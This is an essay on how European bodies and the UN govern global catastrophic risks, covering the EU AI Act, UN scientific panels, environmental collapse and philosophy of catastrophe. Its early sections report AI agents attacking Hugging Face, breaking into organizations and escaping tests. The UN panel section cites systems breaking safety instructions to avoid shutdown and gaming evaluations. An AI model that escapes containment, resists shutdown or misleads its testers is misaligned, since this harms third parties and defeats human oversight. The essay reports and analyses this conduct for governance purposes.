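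The summer's security incidents made the safety questions urgent. Besides the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a report by the broadcaster Euronews that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. If the report is accurate, it is modest evidence for the think tanks' view that binding powers get more from companies than goodwill does.

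These powers have not yet given the Commission a full picture. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public collection of software. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and any effects in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing, and said that formal investigations were still only a possibility.

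Lack of staff is one reason for the slow start. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the whole AI Office has around 125 people, who have many tasks besides the most advanced models. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report.

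Existential-risk researchers have gained a formal role advising the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, chairs its advisory panel of 60 independent scientists. Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and this can lead to an evaluation.

### Models that escape before anyone sells them

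A law that regulates products once they reach the market may apply too late to prevent loss of control, because an AI system could escape while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules don't cover testing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts had reached no clear consensus on the point.

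The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. But its duties fall on "providers", and it is unclear whether a company is the provider of a model it has never offered to anyone.

If a Californian company trained a system only to speed up its own research, and the system escaped and broke into a computer in Lyon, the AI Office could claim authority over the case. It could cite a Commission spokesman's statement that the law applies from the testing phase if loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The company would answer that it had put nothing on the European market, and the courts might take years to decide. Even if the Commission won, recalling a model that nobody had bought would be pointless, so the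 Commission would have to order changes to the company's testing, such as the cut in internet access suggested by Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin. For the most advanced systems, such an order could matter more than any rule about sales.

### Whether Europe has enough leverage

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU as "a distant third" in AI, behind the United States and China. The Act can bind foreign laboratories even if Europe has none of its own, but the lack of European laboratories weakens it in practice. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The threat of exclusion from the European market is also less effective if a company expects to gain more from using its best system internally than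 from selling it to Europeans. And a European ban would not protect Europeans from a model that could kill everyone, because the model could still run in the United States.

The law can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only if it changes how companies train and secure their models worldwide. Testing by outsiders and better security could have that effect, because a company gains little by keeping a less secure copy of the same model for the rest of the world. The Centre for Future Generations' public laboratory might add expertise and bargaining power, but it might also become another competitor.

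The complaint about competitiveness is more convincing for other parts of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the head of Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules affect many ordinary businesses, while the systemic-risk duties, which the EU did not postpone, affect very few. Reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours on the chips in the treaty example above. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that costs 14 million dollars, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Most start-ups spend far less on training, though cheaper chips will bring more of them over the threshold if it isn't raised.

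Not all European companies want a gentler regulator. Most buy AI rather than build the leading models, and would suffer if those models misbehaved. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had stayed silent.

American retaliation may be a greater obstacle. When the EU fined Google 890 million euros in July under another digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A large fine for OpenAI could provoke a trade dispute, so the Commission may prefer promises to penalties. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and Virkkunen said it was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

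### Preparing for disasters of other kinds

The EU deals with pandemics, wars and failed harvests that are not caused by AI through a separate preparedness programme, since the AI Act does not cover them. In October 2024 the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö delivered a report that the Commission had requested on preparedness. He recommended that households be able to manage for 72 hours without help and that about a fifth of the EU budget go to security and crisis preparedness. The Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 turned much of his report into 30 main actions, including larger stockpiles and closer cooperation between civilian and military authorities.

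The strategy takes an all-hazards approach, which means preparing for many kinds of catastrophe together by planning for needs they share, such as food, energy and communication. In principle this includes global catastrophes, and both documents discuss pandemics and armed attack. But neither explains how Europeans would eat if soot from a nuclear war ruined harvests worldwide for several years. A household with supplies for 72 hours can wait for a neighbouring region or country to send help, but in a worldwide famine those neighbours would also be short of food.

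Biological risks have received more attention. The Centre for Future Generations pressed for the strategy and the EU's plans for medical supplies to include protection against engineered diseases, and claims some credit for making biosecurity a priority in a planned Biotech Act. The Commission has promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats to the EU by the end of 2026. If that assessment omits a worldwide loss of harvests, national planners will have little reason to prepare for one.

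## Working through the United Nations

Most countries have no leading AI laboratory and lack a market large enough to make such laboratories obey their laws, but a pandemic, a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI system could still affect them. The United Nations (UN) gives each of its 193 member states one vote in the General Assembly. Speakers in *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) called the UN the only forum where all countries have an equal seat on AI. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has tried since 2021 to persuade diplomats there to take global catastrophes seriously.

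### Why every state should have a seat

In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (2021), the institute's founders, Stauffer and Seifert, argue that protection from global catastrophe is a public good because a country that pays for it cannot keep the benefit to itself. They conclude that governments neglect it and have to coordinate.

Suppose that a system for detecting new diseases costs 1 billion dollars and would save 200 equally large countries 100 billion in total. Each country's share of the benefit is

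100 billion / 200 = 500 million dollars,

so no country would pay for the system alone. If they all contribute, each pays 5 million for a benefit of 500 million. But each would do slightly better if the other 199 paid, which is why they need an agreement. Future generations would benefit too, and they can neither contribute nor vote. Democratic institutions respond to people who are alive and enfranchised, as Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, points out.

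Existential risk is a good reason for countries to cooperate, but cooperation doesn't always require every country to take part. The case for universal membership is strongest for engineered diseases, because an outbreak could start in any country with a suitable laboratory. It is weaker for the most advanced AI. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent, so a treaty between the two would cover most of it. The other 191 UN members can still object that they would bear the risk without any say in it. African researchers who favour coalitions of countries without leading laboratories make the same objection. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm wants stronger international institutions for environmental dangers as well.

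### Training diplomats quietly

Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, who had founded an effective altruism group in Geneva in 2015, launched the Simon Institute in March 2021. They named it after Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited information and attention. They thought policymakers needed help using the existing research on catastrophes. Geneva was convenient for this because almost every government has a diplomatic mission there. Most longtermist policy groups at the time worked on American or British policy.

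Unlike the Dutch campaigners, Stauffer and Seifert avoided publicity. They feared it could backfire on an organization that had not yet earned diplomats' trust, so they planned no campaigns or policy recommendations "in the foreseeable future". They offered training instead, such as a three-hour exercise about governing an outbreak of an engineered disease. They gave themselves two years to show results to a board that included the head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

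The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance counted 18 events and 504 attendees in its first-year review. A disease exercise proved hard to run because diplomats had little time and many would have needed security clearance. A dinner during a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in November 2021 went better. Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute met senior delegates there. The dinner cost 6,000 to 7,000 dollars, and a grantmaker said they would have paid about 50,000 dollars for it. That figure is a sympathetic funder's estimate of what the access was worth, and it isn't evidence that any delegation changed its position.

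Diplomats also asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so many current ones already seemed dangerous. The institute could use COVID-19 and the nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine as examples that diplomats recognized. It concluded that an official UN document mentioning existential risk would also help, because diplomats could cite it without defending the idea themselves.

### What governments kept in 2024

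UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the report *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. According to the Simon Institute, Toby Ord and staff from the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute used personal contacts in Guterres's office to help introduce the concept of existential risk. People from the field's British and American core had therefore reached the UN before the Simon Institute, its Geneva offshoot, had much influence there. The Simon Institute considered 17 of the report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals and made them its priority.

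Guterres's office expanded the proposals into policy briefs in 2023. The institute, by then no longer reluctant to recommend policies, published responses. Governments negotiated their own version, the Pact for the Future, and adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. They also adopted two annexes to the Pact, a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*).

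In *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1*, Estier (2023) called for a declaration on future generations, a special envoy and a more ambitious Futures Lab, a UN unit for thinking about long-term trends. Governments adopted the declaration as a political commitment that no court can enforce, with a high-level review in 2028. They only took note of the proposal for an envoy, and they dropped Guterres's idea of a permanent intergovernmental forum for future generations. He had also suggested in 2021 that the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence, could represent people not yet born, but governments left it dormant.

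Governments cut back the proposed Emergency Platform more. Kosolapova traces the proposal to Guterres's concern that a shock in one country or sector can quickly spread to others. The United Nations described the platform as a set of protocols to activate when needed, with no standing body. After an eruption that ruined harvests, for example, the Secretary-General could have used them to bring together grain exporters, shipping companies, lenders and aid agencies. Estier responded to this proposal too, in *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2* (2023). But some governments feared that a Secretary-General could use the platform to interfere in their affairs. In the final Pact, governments asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within his existing authority and in consultation with them. He can still call a meeting after an eruption, but he would have to work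 out the procedure while food stocks ran down.

The most successful work was on digital governance. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with diplomats, academics, companies and others, then submitted proposals for the Global Digital Compact, including one for AI safety standards that work across borders while respecting countries' different values and laws. The institute later wrote a seven-page response to the first draft. Schmidt (2024) warmly recommended the response in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*.

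In the Compact, governments called for compatible AI standards and agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Guterres's advisory body on AI, with 39 members from every continent, had recommended both. Two of its rapporteurs wrote in The Asset that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were not party to any AI governance framework. In 2023 Guterres also welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but governments did not create one.

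It is hard to tell how much of this the Simon Institute achieved. Guterres had proposed an envoy, a Futures Lab and a declaration before Estier endorsed them, so the declaration's survival is weak evidence of the institute's influence. Existential-risk researchers got their vocabulary into the Pact, where governments describe "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They had less success securing new offices and procedures.

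In its first year, the institute avoided specialising in AI because a general approach to risk suited diplomats better and seemed less partisan. It now focuses on "frontier AI diplomacy", according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, and teaches diplomats and civil servants about the most advanced systems. Open Philanthropy, a major American funder of the field, gave the institute a two-year grant of 1.46 million dollars under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures.

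### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the AI panel and the dialogue in 2025. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Morse, Trager and Lall tried to solve the problem of making the panel both scientifically rigorous and legitimate in the eyes of governments. The best-qualified specialists work disproportionately in a few rich countries, and a panel made up only of them might not convince other countries. After two revisions of the draft, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, listed serious doubts that the new bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

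The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). They limit both bodies to non-military AI, whereas the Dutch treaty plan would ideally cover military models too. The Secretary-General proposes 40 panel members, no more than two from any one country, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that Guterres made an open call for candidates. There were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, according to Shein's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). In February 2026 the Assembly appointed his 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

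Two members are American, two are Chinese, eight come from African countries, and one is from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 inhabitants. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who also spoke at the Dutch debates, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It sees two main routes to catastrophe. Advanced AI could help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, or people could lose control of the AI itself.

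On loss of control, the panel builds its argument from several observations:

- AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, already violate instructions in some cases, and nobody can guarantee that they won't.
- In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading models are getting better at recognizing tests and can give misleading results, so a good score is less reassuring than it looks.
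- Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. If this speeds up progress, people may have to control systems that can outsmart them.

These observations support the claim that reliable control is lacking, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. The panel's executive summary neither gives a probability nor mentions extinction. The members cite studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but list the size of the risk as a gap in the evidence. Bengio went a little further in a press release by the United Nations (2026), saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa spoke of risks "to our species".

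Catastrophe takes up only part of the report, which also covers jobs, schools, farming, children's rights and neglected languages. This reflects what many governments want from the UN. For example, the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues for using the panel and the dialogue to coordinate AI governance in support of development in the Global South. As with the EU's AI law, this breadth attracts support but leaves less time to discuss loss of control.

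Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had set out priorities and a sequence of steps. But under the 2025 terms, the meeting ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement between states. According to IISD, Guterres put forward four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. A red line would be something no developer may let an AI system do, but the meeting could not impose one. Governments will meet again in New York in 2027, when the panel's full report is also due.

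### A second panel, on nuclear war

Ireland and New Zealand persuaded the General Assembly to set up another scientific panel in December 2024, this time on the effects of nuclear war. The last comparable UN study was from 1988. The Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists in July 2025, and they must report to the Assembly in 2027.

Their task is to examine the local, regional and global effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterwards, including radiation and the effects on climate, health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and the number of people who would starve depends heavily on that amount. A range of estimates accepted by scientists from many countries would help any government plan its food supply. It would also help in assessing Bostrom's assumption that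 humanity would recover from a war between India and Pakistan.

When a committee of the Assembly voted on the proposal in November 2024, 144 states supported it and 30 abstained. Three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Russia, voted against. Britain argued that the world already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be, but much less is known about its effects on harvests on other continents than about the blast and burns. The vote shows that a majority of UN members can commission research that powerful states oppose. A majority cannot make those states disarm, however. Many of the same governments have supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons since 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

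### Slow bodies and small states

Critics object that the UN is too slow for AI and cannot bind anyone. The panel's own report supports the first complaint. Its members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and its first report came out 21 months later. Over that time, the length would have grown by a factor of between

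2^(21/7) = 8 and 2^(21/4) ≈ 38.

Most of the delay was political, as the scientists needed less than five months once the Assembly had appointed them. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, but the AI panel decides what to publish and plans shorter briefs between its main reports, so it can now probably keep up with the research reasonably well. It is less clear whether governments will act on its findings. "Do not wait," Guterres told governments at the launch, according to UN News (2026). Later that month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither the panel nor the dialogue had the power to demand the company's records.

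The second complaint is therefore more serious. The panel reviews existing evidence, much of which depends on what developers choose to disclose, while the EU's AI Office can order a company to hand over documents. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, also voted against the panel's membership.

Defenders of working through the UN reply that small states benefit even from non-binding measures. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess the most capable models, and without the panel they would have to rely largely on companies or on the American and Chinese governments. The panel also draws attention to risks that a laboratory in California may overlook. For example, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed for American users may miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile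 money and a local language. A delegate from a small country can cite such findings when a company claims that its model is safe.

Climate diplomacy suggests that this kind of standing gives states some influence. Small island states used it to get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement of 2015, but global emissions kept rising for years afterwards. Governments had more success with the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed on binding cuts to the chemicals that damaged it, and every UN member eventually joined the treaty. Agreement was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were being developed. Few companies build the most advanced AI either, but a government that gives it up has no substitute that offers the same military and commercial advantages.

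## Environmental breakdown and social collapse as the central danger

Many researchers in Sweden, Germany and France expect a global catastrophe to begin with environmental damage that diplomacy has failed to stop. They think damaged Earth systems and fragile societies will weaken each other over decades, with or without a rogue AI or an engineered disease.

Johan Rockström, a Swedish scientist who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, helped develop the best-known account of the environmental danger. In 2009 he and his colleagues proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits to changes such as warming, species loss and fertilizer use. Staying within them should preserve the stable conditions of the past 12,000 years, in which people learned to farm and build cities. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Rockström and Fatima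 Denton of the United Nations University write that humanity has crossed seven of the nine.

Crossing a boundary raises the risk of disaster but need not cause one at once. A tipping point is a more abrupt threshold, past which part of the Earth system shifts into a new state and often cannot shift back. Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo writes in the same volume that scientists recognize more than 20 parts of the system that could tip, and that warm-water coral reefs have already reached their threshold. One such change can set off another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, and weaker currents can dry out the northern Amazon. The dying forest then releases carbon, which warms Greenland further.

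### From a hot summer to a fallen government

The social half of the argument is easiest to follow through wheat. Warming makes severe heat and drought more common, so the chance grows that one bad summer will hit several exporting countries together. Suppose that the world grows 800 million tonnes of wheat and trades 200 million of them, and that the exporters lose 40 million tonnes. The world has lost only 5 per cent of its harvest. But the exporters' governments fear their own voters and restrict sales abroad to keep bread cheap at home. If their people go on eating as much as before, the whole loss comes out of trade:

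40 million / 200 million = 20 per cent.

Importers still need food, so they bid against each other. If every 10 per cent rise in price makes them buy only 2 per cent less, the price has to nearly triple before demand falls by a fifth. A government that paid 2.5 billion dollars for 10 million tonnes would then need about 7 billion for the same amount. It can borrow, cut other spending or let the price of bread rise. Any of these may lead to mass protests where people already distrust their rulers.

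If the government falls and no effective one replaces it, farmers may lack fuel and fertilizer for the next crop. Fighting and refugees then strain neighbouring countries. Richer governments spend more on borders and armies and less on cutting emissions, so the next bad summer is hotter and hits weaker states.

The early links in this chain have already happened. Rice prices roughly tripled in 2007–08 without a major harvest failure, after India, Vietnam and others restricted exports and importers panicked. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices from 2006 to 2008. In August 2010 Russia banned wheat exports after a heatwave and drought. Within six months, protesters had driven out the rulers of Tunisia and of Egypt, the world's largest wheat importer.

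The later links in the chain have much less support. Protesters in Tunis and Cairo had many grievances besides the price of food, and most wheat-importing countries kept their governments. The chain would end in worldwide collapse only if new shocks arrived faster than societies could recover from old ones, which has not yet happened in the modern global economy.

### The Global Challenges Foundation

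László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born investor who made his fortune on the Swedish stock market, founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012. He gave it about 500 million kronor, roughly half his wealth at the time. According to the foundation's staff, he often said that the world had no adequate way to manage unlikely events with extreme consequences.

He wanted to change how the world is governed. In 2015 the foundation said that climate change, other environmental damage and political violence seemed insurmountable without an international body that could make binding decisions. The following year it offered $5 million in prizes for designs of better global governance. In May 2018 three entries received $600,000 each. One proposed thoroughly reforming the UN, another proposed moving many of the UN's tasks to other organizations, and the third proposed using AI to support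 public deliberation across borders.

The foundation has since backed many smaller reforms. Its partners want a UN commissioner for future generations, a global council on climate and nature, a treaty on autonomous weapons and a new international crime of ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment. It also finances the Earth Commission, a group of scientists that Rockström and Denton chair (Earth Commission, *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report*, 2025). Rockström has also sat on the foundation's board, so his chapter is not independent support for its priorities.

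The Global Challenges Foundation notes that governments have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of environmental and development targets they have agreed on, and concludes that the present system is inadequate. A sceptic could reply that governments that ignore their existing promises may also ignore a new council or commissioner.

### From twelve risks to five

The foundation's early work was much closer to the core's. Dennis Pamlin, a Swedish policy adviser, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015). The institute hosted one of their two expert workshops. They looked for dangers with a potentially "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse of civilization into great suffering from which it never recovers. The table compares their list with the 2026 list.

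| Risks in 2015 | Risks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Climate change |
| Ecological catastrophe | Biodiversity collapse |
| Nuclear war | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Artificial intelligence | AI in military decision-making |
| Major asteroid impact | Near-Earth asteroids |
| Global pandemic, synthetic biology, super-volcano, nanotechnology, global system collapse, bad global governance, unknown consequences | No separate chapter |

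The list shrank in stages. The foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* no longer included nanotechnology but added solar geoengineering, the deliberate dimming of sunlight to cool the planet. The 2020 edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020*, still covered pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI in general.

The Global Challenges Foundation presented its latest selection as five of the biggest risks and did not claim it was complete, so the omission of pandemics does not mean the foundation now thinks them harmless. It is still interested in system collapse and bad governance, which are now discussed in every chapter. The experts at the 2015 workshops had added global system collapse to the list of risks, so the idea had supporters in the core too.

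The treatment of AI changed more. Pamlin and Armstrong considered extremely intelligent AI unique because it was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser harm. In the 2026 volume, the political scientist Denise Garcia writes about armed forces that adopt AI faster than diplomats can agree on rules for it. AI appears there as another strain on human institutions, and hardly at all as a rival to humanity. However, the foundation published the volume in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It now issues these reports every two years, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), so it has not had to revise its list since the attack.

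The foundation still includes asteroids, though one wider than 5 kilometres hits the Earth only about once in 20 million years. They are its best example of working governance. On 29 January 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in December 2032 at 1.3 per cent. Any figure above 1 per cent triggers an international warning, so the UN notified all its member states. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent and fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region but not the world.

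The foundation's staff point out that no comparable procedure exists for a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents, which they consider far more probable than an asteroid strike. The contrast is fair, but a warning system alone would not leave countries equally prepared for both. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path within weeks, and no industry profits from letting it hit. Protecting the currents means giving up fossil fuels that many countries still want to burn.

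### Collapsology in France

French collapsologists go further and expect industrial civilization to break down within the lifetime of people alive today. Pablo Servigne, an agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a resilience consultant, coined the word *collapsologie*, partly as a joke, in their book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* (2015), translated as *How Everything Can Collapse*. They borrowed their definition of collapse from Yves Cochet, a mathematician and former French environment minister. By his definition, a society has collapsed when legally regulated services no longer provide most of its people with basic goods such as water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost.

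Servigne and Stevens mostly assemble other people's research. They combine the planetary boundaries with evidence that banks and supply chains spread failures from country to country, and with studies of how societies become stuck with harmful technologies. They also stress that energy is getting harder to obtain. If an oilfield yields 20 units of energy for each unit used in extraction, producers use 5 per cent of the output. If the ratio falls to 5, they use 20 per cent, and less remains for everything else.

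Another source is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In their standard run, industry and population grow into the twenty-first century and then decline. The Australian scientist Graham Turner later found that the real figures had followed this run quite closely, but while the curves were still rising. At that stage, a world heading for collapse may look much like one heading for a stable plateau, so the match is weak evidence for the decline.

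In the newspaper *Libération* in 2017, Cochet also called the collapse of globalized society possible from 2020, probable by 2025 and certain by about 2030. It had not collapsed by late 2026. Servigne and Stevens were more careful about timing, though they openly rely on intuition as well as reason. They recommend building local networks of mutual aid in advance, because they expect people in a disaster to cooperate more than films suggest.

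The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz objects that collapsologists confuse running out of fossil fuels with overheating the planet. He argues that the climate is in danger because there is too much coal, oil and gas to burn, and the economy that burns them is thriving. The philosophers Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, in *Le pire n'est pas certain* (2020), add that talk of one general collapse hides many separate disasters that politics could still prevent. Fressoz's objection is strong against the argument from scarce energy but weaker against the argument from harvests and trade, which would hold even if fuel were plentiful.

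### Three philosophers of catastrophe

Collapsologists draw on an older European debate about how to warn people of a disaster they can still avert. Günther Anders, a German-born philosopher who settled in Vienna, began it after Hiroshima. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. A person can mourn one death or picture ten, but cannot feel fear or remorse on the scale of a bomb that kills millions. Anders therefore wanted people to train their imagination. He thought that humanity would always live in the "time of the end", because nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb, and that the task was to make that time last.

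Anders also rewrote the story of Noah. In his version, nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and tells a curious crowd that he is grieving for the people who will die tomorrow, including them. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may turn out false. Anders said that he too predicted the apocalypse only in order to be wrong.

Hans Jonas, who had studied with Anders under Martin Heidegger, turned the warning into an ethical rule. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. He argued that when experts disagree about a powerful technology, decision-makers should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. He accepted that individuals may risk their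 own lives, but held that nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better, however good the odds.

Jonas thus shares the core's concern with extinction, but for different reasons. He holds that we have a duty to ensure that human beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. He doesn't derive this duty by multiplying future lives by probabilities, and he denies that people who do not yet exist have a right to be born. His rule would forbid a one-in-a-million gamble with humanity even for an enormous benefit, whereas someone who calculates expected gains might accept it. The rule is less helpful when every option carries some danger. For example, banning nuclear power might avoid one catastrophe but make another more likely by prolonging the use of coal.

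In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people know enough about the coming disasters but do not believe what they know. He thinks that caution about uncertain risks does not address this disbelief, which he considers the real difficulty. As long as people see a catastrophe as one of several possible futures, they assume that a different one will happen. Dupuy wants them to treat the future as fixed and the catastrophe as part of it, then act as if they were looking back from it. This leads to a paradox, because if they prevent the catastrophe, the future they treated as fixed does not happen.

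A simple example shows what he is looking for. Suppose that the risk of some disaster is 40 per cent without a warning, and that each percentage point a trusted forecaster announces prompts enough action to cut it by three points. If she announces 40 per cent, the public reacts so strongly that the risk falls to zero, and her forecast looks foolish. Only one forecast is still correct after people have acted on it:

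p = 40 − 3p, so p = 10.

Dupuy too wants a prediction that isn't undermined when people believe it, though he would not call the remaining danger an ordinary probability. He thinks the image of the future should be terrible enough that people want to avoid it and credible enough that they act, and that it should come true only by accident. He has therefore criticized the collapsologists for announcing collapse as a certainty, which leaves people nothing to do except prepare for the aftermath.

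Heidelberg University's Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies opened in 2021 with money from the German research ministry, under the literary scholar Robert Folger and the archaeologist Thomas Meier. It invites scholars of history, religion, literature and other fields to study how people have imagined and lived through the end of their world. The Spanish conquest, for example, destroyed whole societies in the Americas, and the survivors had to build a life among the remains. Such cases offer evidence about who suffers in a collapse and what people manage to save, though they cannot establish the probability of a global one.

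### Doomsday in Vienna

These concerns met on 12 and 13 November 2026 at a conference on end-of-the-world predictions in Vienna. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Doomsday Conference*, the research institute chose the date because the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had predicted in 1960 that the world would end on 13 November 2026. They had noticed that the population was growing faster and faster, roughly as

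population ≈ 180 billion / years left until that date.

The model gives a population of 2.7 billion for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. For late 2016 it gives 18 billion, more than twice the real number, and for 13 November 2026 it gives an infinite population. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that the model fits the data from 1600 to about 1950 remarkably well. According to the economist Javier Birchenall, the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law. The collapsologists' critics could make the same objection to curves from 1972. By 2026 the organizers were more concerned about the approaching peak in the world's population.

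Von Foerster was not entirely serious about the date, which was also his birthday. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, which he hoped to restrain with measures such as taxes on larger families. Participants at the conference debated whether such warnings help. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that speakers cited acid rain and the ozone layer, where dire predictions and growing evidence led governments to cut pollution. Forecasts of deaths from COVID-19 prompted lockdowns that helped to prevent the worst. That success also exposed the forecasters to accusations of exaggeration, the trap that Dupuy described.

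Warnings about AI, like those of the Dutch campaigners, may instead encourage governments to build it, and the most frightening predictions may attract investors. In the participants' successful examples, as in the story of the carpenter's visit to Noah, people could see what to do next.

Luke Kemp, a collapse researcher affiliated with Cambridge, told the newspaper that societies rarely fall for a single reason. Political turmoil, environmental damage, inequality and new technology reinforce one another, and the Western Roman Empire was in trouble for centuries before it fell in 476. He fears that AI will worsen surveillance and inequality. An analysis he co-wrote ranked Australia as the place where people would be most likely to survive a global disaster, but he thinks that ultimately "there's no place to hide". His views are closer to Stockholm's than to those of many colleagues in Britain,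 so the disagreement does not follow national borders exactly.

### Whether collapse can lead to extinction

The field's British and American core objects mainly that even an immense environmental or social collapse would probably leave survivors. If it killed 99.9 per cent of humanity, eight million people would remain, probably more than were alive when farming began. They would inherit tools, refined metals and libraries that the first farmers lacked. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at only about 1 in 1,000, although he expected climate change to do great harm.

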